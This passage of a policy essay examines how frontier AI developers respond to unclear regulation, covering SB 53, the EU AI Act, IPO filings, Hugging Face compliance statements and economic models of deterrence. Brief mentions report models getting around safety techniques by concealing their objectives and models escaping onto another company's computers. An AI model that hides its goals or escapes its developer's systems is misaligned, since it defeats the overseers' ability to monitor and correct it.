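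In June the government had restricted one of Anthropic's models as too dangerous for foreigners to use. The government thus faulted the company for placing too many limits on its technology and, separately, for placing too few. These positions are compatible if the administration mainly wants to decide for itself who uses powerful models and for what. But a developer can't derive a safety standard from that. It can only ask officials what they want, which is easier for large companies with offices in Washington.

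### What the November election changed

Until November, developers had little reason to expect a federal law on frontier safety. Just Security described bills stalling in committee because of partisanship, competition with China, and disagreement about whether federal law should override state law. In its policy framework, the administration discouraged Congress from overseeing frontier AI and sought to block state rules.

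Democrats then won both houses of Congress by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges strong legislation much more likely than before, partly because campaign groups that favour AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. It cautions that AI seems to have decided few votes outside some local contests.

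Trump can still veto a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. Suppose the election raised the chance that Congress passes a strong bill by the end of 2028 from 10% to 50%, and that any such bill has a 20% chance of becoming law. The overall chance of a law would then rise from 2% to 10%, and a developer would still be unwise to plan as though the law were coming. These numbers are guesses, and the president's views could change after another serious incident.

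The election probably did more to protect the state laws. A Democratic Congress is unlikely to override SB 53 without imposing federal duties in its place, so companies that delayed complying in the hope of a federal override have less reason to wait.

WilmerHale also expects hearings and subpoenas, which don't need the president's signature. Committees could demand the text of the August framework and the correspondence about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The administration might refuse, as it refused the Protect Democracy Project, but Congress can also subpoena the developers, who hold copies of much of the correspondence.

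## How developers interpret unclear rules: filings, surveys and conduct

When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, OpenAI had an obvious reason to call the framework ambiguous. A claim of ambiguity is less suspect in a document that the law requires companies to write whether or not anyone has accused them of anything.

### What companies tell investors

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. Investors can sue if the statement misstates or omits something important, so the company's lawyers list almost everything that could go wrong. Anthropic filed its statement on 26 October 2026, and about 94 of the roughly 300 pages describe risks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The AI commentator Mowshowitz calls such filings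 "mostly repetitious boilerplate" in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). A warning in a filing shows that the company has noticed a risk, but not how likely the company thinks the risk is or whether the company has changed its plans.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that its political engagement and public positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026). It also tells investors that the rules it lobbies for could raise its costs and slow its growth relative to competitors. These warnings are about hostile officials and stricter rules, not unclear rules.

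*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" as grounds for closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors" face. The word "have" means Anthropic is claiming this has already happened, and American courts have sometimes found it misleading to present a risk as hypothetical when it has already occurred. If Anthropic is right, a developer that explains its risks fully can end up worse off than one that keeps them vague. The EU's AI Office gave companies the opposite incentive in August, when it sent no formal request to some developers that had already been talking to it.

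The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard notice that no regulator has approved the shares or the accuracy of the prospectus, and that saying otherwise is a criminal offence. No comparably strict rule applied when Upstart's chief executive said that a no-action letter "validates" AI lending.

In its initial US S-1 filing in 2026, SpaceX, which owns xAI, named the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as regulatory risks for xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). SpaceX also warned that it might lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive imagery made with xAI's tools, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Investors can't learn from these disclosures how xAI interprets the laws.

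Companies are selective even in the documents they must write by law. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter from an investor group complaining that SpaceX had left out Musk's remark that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". A company can also file confidentially at first, as OpenAI did, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Outsiders can't compare OpenAI's account of legal risks with Anthropic's until OpenAI publishes one.

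### Claims about the AI Act on Hugging Face

Smaller developers file nothing with the SEC, but many describe their models publicly on Hugging Face. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched the platform for explicit references to the AI Act. They collected public repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Their data covered more than 4.2 million "cards" (pages where owners describe a model, dataset or application), about a million discussions, and over 70 million commits (short notes that record changes to files).

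Two people independently labelled every match, agreed on 96% of them, and then settled the rest. They discarded more than half of the matches, many because "AIA" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

| Source | Relevant mentions of the Act | Statements about compliance or responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 1,394 | 1,129 |
| Discussions | 41 | 16 |
| Commits | 132 | 63 |

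Only 0.033% of the cards mention the Act. Most owners of the other cards probably have no duties under it, so their silence doesn't mean they are ignoring it. The search also missed owners who met a requirement without naming the Act, and the researchers excluded non-English text.

The content of the owners' statements is more revealing than their number. The typical statement is a few sentences long and is more likely to address who is responsible for compliance than how the owner achieved it. Some owners declare that their model complies. Others tell European users that the Act governs their use of the model and leave them to work out what that means. Such statements take almost no effort to write and give a regulator little to check.

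Nine cards claim that the Act, or part of it, does not apply. One owner argued that a model was not "general-purpose" because its training took fewer than 10^23 computing operations, and attributed this threshold to the Act. But the Act defines general-purpose models without any computing threshold. The figure comes from Commission guidelines, which use it as an indication and do not bind anyone. (The Act's own figure, 10^25, is the one for systemic risk.)

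The owner had mistaken a regulator's signal for the law. The mistake may never matter, because the Commission is unlikely to pursue a developer for relying on the Commission's figure. But a court could interpret the definition differently, and a model below the threshold may still fall under other parts of the Act, such as the rules on labelling AI-generated content. One card can't show how common this confusion is.

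Another owner called its work "uncertified" on the grounds that "no competent authority exists to confer EU AI Act conformity". This owner drew a conclusion about its own duties from its belief that no authority existed. But most duties on general-purpose models require no certificate, so a provider can breach them even if no authority exists to issue one.

At least one company changed what it offered. The developer of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators, announced in a discussion that it had retired versions 2.0 and 2.1, partly to "get ahead of" AI Act requirements due in 2026 and partly to tidy up its range of models. Both versions had newer replacements, so the company probably lost little by retiring them.

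The study provides little evidence about frontier developers. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their leading models for download on Hugging Face, and they have lawyers who can distinguish guidelines from statutes.

### Why organisations abandon AI systems

If unclear rules often stop AI projects, legal uncertainty should appear among the reasons organisations give for dropping them. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) looked for those reasons in a public database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners.

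The study found 91 abandoned systems in the incident database. Legal or regulatory concerns contributed to 37 or 38 of them (the study gives both counts), or about two in five, and ethical concerns contributed to 81. But the legal category covers much more than uncertainty about the rules. Often the problem was data protection or anti-discrimination law that already applied, and a company that drops a hiring tool because it discriminates may fully understand the law.

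The database also records mainly public controversies, and organisations had already deployed 85% of the 91 systems before abandoning them. It would not capture a project that a company's lawyers stopped at the first meeting because nobody could tell whether it was legal.

The survey was better suited to finding such projects, because respondents could describe systems that never launched. But only 28 people gave usable answers, and they described 12 abandoned systems. According to the detailed answers, only two of the 12 involved any legal concern, and only one respondent named a "lack of regulatory guidance". That respondent, who described an AI tool to support software engineers, also blamed changing priorities, weak support from leadership, a shortage of data and a long timetable, and nothing suggests that clearer guidance would have saved the project.

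One case in 12 is about 8%, but even if the 12 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 40%. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through professional networks. The survey does show that projects are often abandoned for more ordinary reasons. Most of the abandoned projects had problems in development, such as data that was hard to label.

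### How managers respond to news of regulation

An older experiment measured the effect of regulation more directly. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?* (2022), Cuéllar, Larsen, Lee and Webb surveyed more than a thousand managers at American companies. They randomly assigned each manager to first read about one of four kinds of regulation, or none: a general AI law like one then before Congress, action by the agency responsible for the manager's industry, existing law such as negligence and civil rights, or a privacy law like California's.

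Managers who read about regulation rated safety, privacy, discrimination and transparency as more important, but were less inclined to adopt AI. They also planned to spend more on AI strategy, including its ethical side, and less on training staff and buying AI software.

Because the researchers assigned the information at random, the differences between groups are good evidence of its effect on what managers said they would do, but they don't show whether the managers later did it. The managers were also deciding whether to use AI in their businesses, before ChatGPT existed, and a retailer's choice to buy less software is very different from a frontier developer's choice to postpone a model. The experiment compared managers who read about regulation with managers who did not, so it can't separate the effect of unclear rules from that of regulation in general.

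### Models that stay inside the company

A frontier developer can also use a new model internally without releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the EU AI Act, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law treat such models. These models often have weaker safeguards than public ones and more access to the company's code and computers.

SB 53 requires large developers to review their risk assessments when they decide to release a model or to use it "extensively internally". The RAISE Act has nearly the same requirement. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the hours of use, the systems the model can reach or how much the company depends on the model's work.

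Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January and gives it to ten researchers. In February the developer connects it to the company's code, and in March lets it launch training runs. By May several hundred engineers depend on it, but nobody has announced a launch. In each of those months, the developer could honestly believe that extensive use had not yet begun. A powerful model could therefore run with wide access for months before the company carries out the review.

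California would have difficulty seeing how developers interpret its rules. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments every three months, but not the underlying test results, and the state has no independent way to check the summaries. Developers also decide which changes to a model are large enough to require new disclosures, so many small changes can add up to a much more capable system without triggering a disclosure.

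European law is broader but less direct. The AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but its duties for general-purpose models begin only when a provider places one on the market. According to the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models that companies use internally, because companies usually connect these models to tools and other software. Nobody has tested this interpretation. Even if it is right, Kwon and Casper expect officials to see mainly the developer's general safety framework and incident reports, because developers owe the detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market.

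The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would prohibit noncompliant developers from releasing a model. That prohibition would not affect a developer that kept its model in-house.

This analysis covers legal texts as they stood in January 2026 and does not show that any developer has exploited the gaps. The exact meaning of "extensively" may hardly matter for the largest companies' established models. Anthropic tells investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research, and any sensible definition would cover that. A new model used by a small team is harder to classify. California could settle many such cases by basing the definition on access. For example, it could count internal use as extensive once a model can change the company's software without a person's approval.

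Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that general law already fills part of the gap. But he could sue only because the escaped models had reached another company's computers. If a model had misbehaved without leaving its developer's computers, he would probably have found out only if an employee had reported it.

### Why developers oppose early, detailed rules

Developers asked for some of the ambiguity they face. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to SB 1047, the California safety bill that Newsom later vetoed. He wrote that the science of testing AI models was very new, and that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A year earlier, OpenAI had urged the US government to help develop the "nascent" methods for measuring risks and capabilities. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes both statements.

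The argument is reasonable up to a point. If a law requires a particular test and researchers later show that the test misses dangerous abilities, companies may keep running it just because the law requires it. Anthropic's record on legislation is consistent with the argument. The company opposed SB 1047 but endorsed SB 53, under which each developer writes its own safety framework.

Yew and Judge are more suspicious. They argue that voluntary evaluations can also serve as lobbying, because they present companies as the technical authorities and make self-governance look adequate. Companies that release open-source models, they say, can similarly take advantage of ambiguous definitions and help to secure exemptions. Their argument is about how these practices affect regulation, not whether the tests are useful, and it doesn't establish that any company wanted a particular law to be vague.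 But a flexible rule benefits the company that gets to interpret it, whatever the company's motives, as OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

The claim that the science is too young also has no natural end date. Nolan reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 filing, says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If measurement gets harder as models improve, lawmakers who wait for mature tests may wait indefinitely. A company that argues in good faith that the science is too young should be able to say what result would justify a detailed rule.

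Anthropic has since moved some way towards specific limits. Lansing cites a Politico report that the company's representatives have been promoting a bill that would let the government block a model posing an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. The number is exact, but the meaning of "imminent risk" would still be open to dispute.

Companies that resist detailed rules also complain about uncertainty, as Meta did when it rejected the EU's Code of Practice. These positions can be consistent, since a developer may want both freedom over how to meet a rule and certainty about when it will be punished. Giving developers both may not serve the public, because they would keep the benefit of a vague duty while the regulator could no longer punish conduct it had not warned them about.

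### What developers do when the rules are unclear

Lawyers at Anthropic and OpenAI have described two approaches to unclear rules. At a conference in Dublin in 2025, Anthropic's associate general counsel, Ronan Davy, said of the AI Act that "there is going to be ambiguity, and that's OK", and advised companies to build a compliance programme and expect to keep revising it. IAPP reported that Emma Redmond, his counterpart at OpenAI, wanted a working relationship with regulators so that the company could learn how they interpret the rules. Both approaches allow a company to proceed while the rules are still unclear.

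A more drastic response is to withhold a product from a region. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not offer its next multimodal Llama model, which could process both images and text, to customers in the EU, blaming "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The main problem was how data protection authorities would apply the GDPR to training, not the AI Act. Meta still planned to release the model in Britain, where data protection law is nearly identical, so by its own account it was avoiding the unpredictability of the EU's regulators, not the text of the law. The announcement may also have been partly a bargaining move, since it put pressure on those regulators while they were deciding whether Meta could train on Europeans' posts.

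| Response | Who has done it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead on its own interpretation | Meta in Britain, after the ICO's statement; OpenAI with GPT-5.3-Codex | The company may have thought the law was clear and on its side |
| Ask the regulator first | OpenAI, Meta and LinkedIn in Ireland | Ireland's regulator expects to hear from them |
| Delay | Meta, which paused AI training in Europe in 2024 | Regulators had asked it to |
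| Withhold from a region | Meta, with multimodal Llama | Pressure on regulators |
| Retire a product | The developer of Stable Diffusion | The versions were old |
| Add statements about compliance | Owners of models on Hugging Face | The statements are almost free, and some copy a template |

The table can't show how common each response is. Going ahead produces a public product, and talks with a regulator may appear in the regulator's annual report, but a company that drops a plan usually tells nobody. Delays and cancellations are therefore easy to undercount, though they can also be exaggerated. In June 2026, after the government restricted Anthropic's Fable model, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that this style of regulation had a "chilling effect" on research. He was making a prediction and gave no example of a cancelled project, and by October OpenAI had another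 leading model, Astra, on the market.

There is also little sign of over-documentation, where a company writes far more than the law requires in case a regulator later asks for it. Most of the statements on Hugging Face are too short to count. Anthropic's remark about "less transparent competitors" implies that it discloses more than some rivals, but Anthropic presents this as part of its commitment to safety, not as a response to unclear law.

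The same developer can be bold in one case and cautious in another, so it makes little sense to sort developers into those two groups. Meta, which appears in four of the six rows if its talks with Ireland's regulator are counted, went ahead with training in Britain but held back a model in the EU. Other companies would have built that model into their own products, and Meta could not easily have recalled it after release.

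## Does uncertainty make firms more careful? Models and experiments

Meta trained AI on British users' posts despite unclear rules, but said that unpredictable regulators led it to withhold a model from the EU. An economic model from the 1980s explains how uncertainty can make a firm either more or less careful. Craswell and Calfee presented it in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), which they developed from a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985).

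### How much care a firm buys under a vague standard

Suppose the law requires "reasonable" care, and a firm learns what a court considers reasonable only after it has chosen its precautions. Let x be the amount the firm spends on care, F(x) the chance that the court judges this amount inadequate, and D the penalty multiplied by the chance that anyone pursues the firm. A firm that wants the lowest average cost chooses x to minimise:

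x + D·F(x)

The first term is the cost of care, and the second is the firm's expected penalty. In this simple version, the penalty is the same however far the firm falls short.

If the standard is clear and D is large enough, the firm spends exactly what the law requires. A vague standard has two opposing effects. It gives the firm a reason to spend somewhat more than the likely requirement, as protection against a strict judge. But it may also reduce the protection each dollar of care provides, because a lenient judge might let a careless firm escape liability and a strict one might punish a firm that tried hard.

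Suppose D is 120 and the firm thinks the required care follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, so the court will probably require between 95 and 105. A firm that spends 100 has an even chance of falling short, so its expected penalty is 60. Spending another 5 cuts that chance to 16% and saves 41 in expected penalties. The firm keeps adding care until one more unit saves only one unit of expected penalty, which happens at about 111. Its total expected cost is then 113, less than the 120 it would expect to pay if it spent nothing.

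If the standard deviation is 50 instead, an extra unit of care never lowers the expected penalty by more than 0.96, which is less than the unit costs. The firm therefore spends nothing on care and expects to pay a penalty of 117.

Between these two cases, care climbs to about 116 as the standard deviation rises from 5. When the standard deviation reaches about 8.7, care drops straight to zero, because complying with a margin of safety has become more expensive than ignoring the rule. A regulator that saw firms becoming more careful as it became vaguer would have no warning that they were about to stop taking care.

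The result also depends on D. This table shows how much care the firm chooses when the required amount is centred on 100:

| Expected penalty for certain failure (D) | Clear rule | Standard deviation 5 | Standard deviation 20 | Standard deviation 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 100 | 111 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 100 | 113 | 138 | 166 |

When D is 60, the firm ignores the rule however clear or vague it is, because complying costs 100. When D is 300, the firm takes the most care under the vaguest rule in the table. In this model, vagueness can therefore increase the effect of a penalty that is already large, but it can't make up for weak enforcement.

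A firm can take too much care. Calfee and Craswell compare the firm's choice with the amount of care that is best for society, and count spending above or below that amount as a failure. If the best amount is 100, the firm that spends 166 wastes 66.

### How the penalty is calculated

A fixed penalty gives the firm a strong reason to stay on the safe side, because it pays as much for falling just short of the standard as for taking no care at all. Calfee and Craswell mostly study penalties that grow with the harm. They compare two rules for firms that a court finds took inadequate care. One makes the firm pay for all the harm it causes, and the other makes it pay only for the harm beyond what the law allowed.

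Uncertainty can lead a firm to take too much or too little care if it must pay for all the harm, but only too little if it pays just for the harm caused by falling short of the standard. In the second case, a firm that falls slightly short owes almost nothing, so it has no reason to add a margin of safety, and it still has some chance of avoiding liability. Regulators that promise proportionate fines treat slight shortfalls fairly, but they also remove most of the pressure that might make firms extra careful under a vague rule.

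The same working paper models an accident that causes a fixed amount of damage, which a firm must pay for if its precautions were inadequate. Even if courts are as likely to set the standard too high as too low, firms may take too much care or too little. Too little care is most likely for very dangerous activities, where the right level of risk is almost zero, because a firm near that level will probably never have an accident and so expects to pay very little. Severe harms from frontier AI fit this case, since the acceptable chance of a catastrophe is tiny. A developer might also be unable to pay for the damage, which would further weaken its incentive to take care.

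Economists often recommend dividing the penalty by the chance of punishment, so that a firm with a 10% chance of punishment would pay ten times the harm. Calfee and Craswell show that this makes the penalty too high when firms must pay for all the harm and the standard is vague, because firms can already lower their chance of punishment by taking more care. A regulator could instead adjust the standard. In the example with a standard deviation of 5, announcing a standard centred on 89 rather than 100 would lead the firm to spend about 100. But the regulator would need to know how uncertain firms were, and according to the working paper, little is known about how changing a stated standard affects courts' decisions.

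In the model, firms care only about average costs. An appendix shows that a firm that dislikes risk has a stronger reason to take too much care if it must pay for all the harm. Experiments can test whether people dislike this kind of risk.

### An experiment with uncertain fines

Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, paid 44 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to make 27 choices each. Each time, a student could keep 40 shekels, then worth about $8, or take another 30 and risk being caught and fined. The fines ranged from 35 to 70 shekels and the chance of being caught from 5% to 60%. At the end, the computer picked two of the choices at random, and the students received or lost real money based on those two.

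The researchers varied what the students knew. In some rounds a student knew the exact fine. In others the fine was one of two amounts, with either equal or unknown odds. The researchers varied the chance of being caught in the same three ways. They kept the average fine and the average chance the same, so only the uncertainty differed. Each cell in the table shows how often students took the extra money, out of 132 choices.

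| Chance of being caught | Exact fine known | Two fines, equal odds | Two fines, unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chance known | 57% | 40% | 37% |
| Two chances, equal odds | 45% | 33% | 29% |
| Two chances, unknown odds | 39% | 33% | 23% |

Students were less willing to take the risk when either the fine or detection was uncertain, and least willing when both were. Most of the change came from replacing one known value with two equally likely ones. Hiding the odds as well had a weaker and less consistent effect.

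One of the researchers had predicted from earlier work that people would prefer uncertain penalties, because people often gamble when all their options involve losses. But the students in this experiment were weighing a possible gain against a possible loss.

The size of the gain also mattered. When taking the money was worth 15 shekels on average after fines, 24 of the 44 students took it under full certainty and only 4 under full uncertainty. When it was worth 24 shekels, 37 took it under full certainty and 23 under full uncertainty. Uncertainty still deterred some students at the higher gain, but just over half broke the rule anyway.

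Taking the money paid more on average in every round, so a company that cared only about average profit would have taken it all 27 times. The students took it in about 38% of their choices. They were much more cautious than the firm in the model, perhaps because they were playing for their own pocket money.

A student who declined the extra money in this experiment could never be fined, whereas a firm under a vague law may take substantial care and still be punished. In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) show in theory that, for people who dislike risk or losses, wrongly punishing the innocent weakens deterrence more than wrongly acquitting the guilty, because it makes obeying the law risky too. A cautious developer might respond to a vague rule by taking more care, but it might also conclude that care offers too little protection to be worthwhile.

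### Uncertainty about what the law means

The students in Jerusalem always knew which option was wrongful and were uncertain only about the consequences. Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, asked whether it matters if people are uncertain about the law itself.

The usual economic analysis treats uncertainty about whether an act is illegal the same way as uncertainty about whether the authorities will punish it. Suppose one act is clearly illegal and the authorities have a 50% chance of punishing it, while another has a 50% chance of being illegal and the authorities will certainly punish it if it is. If the fine is the same, so is the expected penalty. The model above also treats the two acts alike, because it multiplies D by F(x).

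Feldman and Teichman gave each of several hundred students in Israel and the United States one version of a hypothetical scenario. The expected penalty was the same in every version. Students were less willing to comply when the law's meaning was unclear than when the law was clear but enforcement was imperfect.

A likely explanation is that a vague law gives people an excuse. They can adopt the reading that suits them and still feel law-abiding, whereas someone who breaks a clear rule because the police are short of staff knows they are breaking it.

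This finding matters more for AI than the one about fines, because many disputes over AI rules are about what the rules mean. Regulators and developers disagree over when a "legitimate interest" justifies training on personal data, how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, and when a company is using a model "extensively" in-house. OpenAI defended GPT-5.3-Codex by saying that its framework, properly understood, did not require the disputed safeguards, rather than that California was unlikely to sue. If companies think as the students did, vagueness about these terms will produce less care than equal uncertainty about enforcement.

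The study is limited because the students only described what they would do in an imaginary situation, with no money at stake. It also compared two kinds of uncertainty, so it doesn't show that a vague law works worse than a clear one that the authorities always enforce. And "less willing to comply" is harder to interpret when the law is vague, because the less careful choice may turn out to be legal.

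### Pollution after the EPA relaxed enforcement

On 26 March 2020, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced leniency for firms that COVID-19 had prevented from meeting their duties. In *COVID-19 Implications for EPA's Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program*, its head of enforcement, Susan Bodine (2020), wrote that the agency did not generally expect to seek penalties for missed monitoring, sampling or reporting. Firms had to make every effort to comply, document the problem and show, if asked, that the pandemic had caused it.

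Bodine's memo left the limits on pollution in place. A firm that exceeded them because its equipment had failed was supposed to notify the authorities quickly. The memo said the EPA would consider the circumstances, "including the COVID-19 pandemic", but not whether the firm would be penalized. It was fairly clear about paperwork but vague about how the EPA would treat the pollution itself.

Gina McCarthy, who led the Natural Resources Defense Council, called the policy an "open license to pollute", according to SkyTruth's *EPA’s temporary suspension of environmental enforcement seems to have reduced pollution reporting* (2022). AEI's *Correcting the record on the EPA decision to ease reporting requirements* correctly objected that the memo did not change any emissions standard. But the EPA learns of many breaches from firms' own reports, as Claudia Persico of American University pointed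 out in Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*.

The study in that headline, *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic* (Persico and Johnson, 2020), divided counties into two groups using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register of sites that release toxic chemicals. Counties in one group had at least six registered sites. Counties in the other had fewer, but at least one that polluted the air. The study then used daily readings from late February to late April to compare how fine particle levels changed in each group after the announcement.

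After the announcement, particle levels rose by 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre in counties with more sites, relative to other counties. The working paper gives this increase as 12% in some passages and 9% in another. The published article, *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, gives it as 11.8%.

The main doubt is about timing, since lockdowns were spreading across the country in the same weeks. Factory activity, traffic and power use were all changing, probably by different amounts in industrial counties than elsewhere. Persico and Johnson adjusted for stay-at-home orders and for how far people travelled, as measured by their phones. Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID* adds that pollution did not rise after 26 March in the three previous years, so the season alone probably doesn't explain the increase. But county air readings can't show which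 sites polluted more or whether their managers had read the memo.

Other evidence is consistent with less careful monitoring. EDGI's *More Permission to Pollute* describes a decline in EPA enforcement and industry compliance during the pandemic, and SkyTruth concluded that the policy seemed to have reduced pollution reporting. The pandemic itself could explain some of this, because inspectors and testers have to travel. *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*, a study of California, found evidence suggesting that the oil industry could have been polluting as much after the state's shutdown as before it, but too little evidence to say the same of manufacturing.

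During the federal government shutdown of 2018–19, before the pandemic could complicate the comparison, the EPA sent staff home and inspections stopped. Researchers used daily operations and emissions data to compare coal-fired power plants before and after the furlough began, according to Penn State. Particle concentrations around the plants rose. The University Network's *Power Plants May Emit Higher Levels of Pollution During Government Shutdowns* reports an increase of 0.018 to 0.022 in aerosol optical depth, a measure of how much light the particles block.

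The researchers' "best guess", quoted in E&E News' *Coal pollution rose in last shutdown as EPA inspections stopped*, is that plants saved money by switching off equipment that filters out particles, though the researchers did not observe any plant doing this. Nobody measures particle emissions continuously, so if the guess is right, the plants cut the precaution that was hardest to check from a distance.

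Both episodes support the model's prediction that firms take less care when they expect less enforcement. Neither tests whether a vague rule makes firms more careful, because the pollution limits stayed the same and only the chance of being caught and punished changed.

### Publicised penalties at work

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law in the United States. In 2009 it began sending local newspapers and trade publications press releases about employers with large fines. The threshold was $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*.

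In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the labour economist Matthew Johnson used the threshold for press releases as a natural experiment. An employer fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. If other workplaces near the first employer then improve more than those near the second, publicity is a likely cause.

They did improve more. According to Duke University, where Johnson works, a single press release led to a 73% improvement in compliance at other facilities. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. Workers at the other facilities also suffered fewer injuries.

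This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the pollution study offers, but OSHA sees violations only where it sends inspectors, and a press release might change where they go. If inspectors visited safer workplaces after a release, compliance would seem to improve even if no employer had changed anything. Johnson analyzes this problem formally in the appendix to *Regulation by Shaming*. The fall in injuries helps address it, because injuries happen whether or not an inspector visits.

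Other employers can learn from a press release what OSHA considers a serious violation, but they also see that they could face the same embarrassment. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved mainly to avoid costly reactions from their workers. In the model's terms, publicity probably worked more by raising D than by making the standard clearer, so the result is not strong evidence that clear rules work better.

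The effect may also have weakened since then. In its summary of the study, the American Economic Association cites the decline of unions and local newspapers, though workers can now publicise bad conditions on social media.

### What carries over to frontier developers

The model's arithmetic applies to any firm that weighs the cost of care against the cost of a penalty. Suppose adequate testing of a new model costs about $10 million. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, so avoiding one fine would not justify the testing, even if the fine were certain and however vague the duty was. Under the EU AI Act, a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. If it put the chance of the maximum fine at 5%, D would be $30 million, three times the cost of testing. This matches the bottom row of the table, where vagueness increases care.

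These figures are invented, apart from the legal maximums. They understate D in California because a developer there could also lose customers or face lawsuits under other laws, such as the one Attorney General Bonta filed over the Hugging Face break-in. But the figures show why the same vague word could make a company more careful under one law and have no effect under another.

The students' dislike of uncertainty probably carries over less well to large developers, which have lawyers to estimate risks and can absorb fines that would be painful for an individual. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, harmless, and beneficial uncertainty in law*, model firms that care only about average outcomes. Such firms are indifferent when varying enforcement budgets make detection more uncertain, though a similar change deterred the students. But an executive who could lose their job over a scandal may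 be as cautious as the students were.

Baker and Raskolnikov find that uncertainty about what the law requires leaves firms worse off when regulators pursue or punish large breaches more heavily than small ones. In a draft of the article, they use this to explain why well-advised corporations lobby for clarity and will even accept less favourable rules to get it. A small increase in uncertainty may only slightly change how much care a firm takes but noticeably raise its chance of trouble with the regulator. A developer's complaints about unclear rules are therefore weak evidence that those rules have changed how it tests its models. This reasoning covers small changes, not the sudden collapse in the worked example.

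The finding about vague laws is harder to transfer. Good lawyers can warn a company about an unwelcome interpretation of the law, but they can also find a respectable argument for the one it prefers. In the model, the firm can lower F(x) only by taking more care. Under SB 53, a developer can also lower F(x) by promising less in its safety framework.

Repeated contact with regulators also changes the model, because a developer can reduce its uncertainty without changing its precautions by asking officials what they expect, as companies have done in Ireland. Years of silence from a capable regulator should also lower the developer's estimate of D. Uncertainty that makes a company careful in the first year may therefore have little effect by the third. Small developers without such contacts would remain uncertain longer.

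Johnson's result depended on many employers in the same area reading about one of them. Only a few companies build frontier models, and all of them would hear about a large penalty within hours, so a single well-publicised case might influence the whole industry. The companies also have reason to fear how their skilled employees would react, because those employees are hard to replace. But with so few companies and no fines yet under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, nobody can run a comparison like Johnson's.

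The model also treats care as a single quantity, but a developer divides its spending between precautions a regulator can easily see and those it can't. A company that fears a strict reading of the rules could write longer risk assessments and hire more compliance staff without watching its internal tests more closely. If the coal plants did switch off the filters nobody was measuring, the comparable risk in AI is that developers will cut spending on monitoring unreleased models.

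## Should regulators of frontier AI be ambiguous on purpose?

Because vague rules can make a firm either more careful or less, a regulator that keeps frontier developers guessing on purpose is betting on how they will react. The case for deliberate ambiguity rests on four premises:

1. Regulators know too little about frontier AI to write good rules for it.
2. Rules written now would be hard to change, or developers would find ways to satisfy them without making their models safer.
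3. A cautious developer that doesn't know what will bring punishment takes more care.
4. The regulator learns in the meantime and can still act in time to prevent serious harm.

If all four are true, the regulator should for now leave unclear what it will tolerate.

### Wu's defence of threats

In the best-known argument of this kind, *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defended officials who use threats instead of binding rules. He thought threats were most useful when an industry is changing rapidly and the facts are unclear, and much harder to justify in a settled industry.

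Brito (2014), in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, quotes Wu's case for agency threats before attacking it. Wu defines a threat as a speech, warning letter, interpretation or private meeting in which officials warn that they may act over a firm's conduct. He argues that without threats, an agency facing a new technology must either make law that will last for years and rest on poor facts, or ignore the industry while its habits form without public input. A threat is faster than a law, and the agency can usually retract it if it proves unnecessary.

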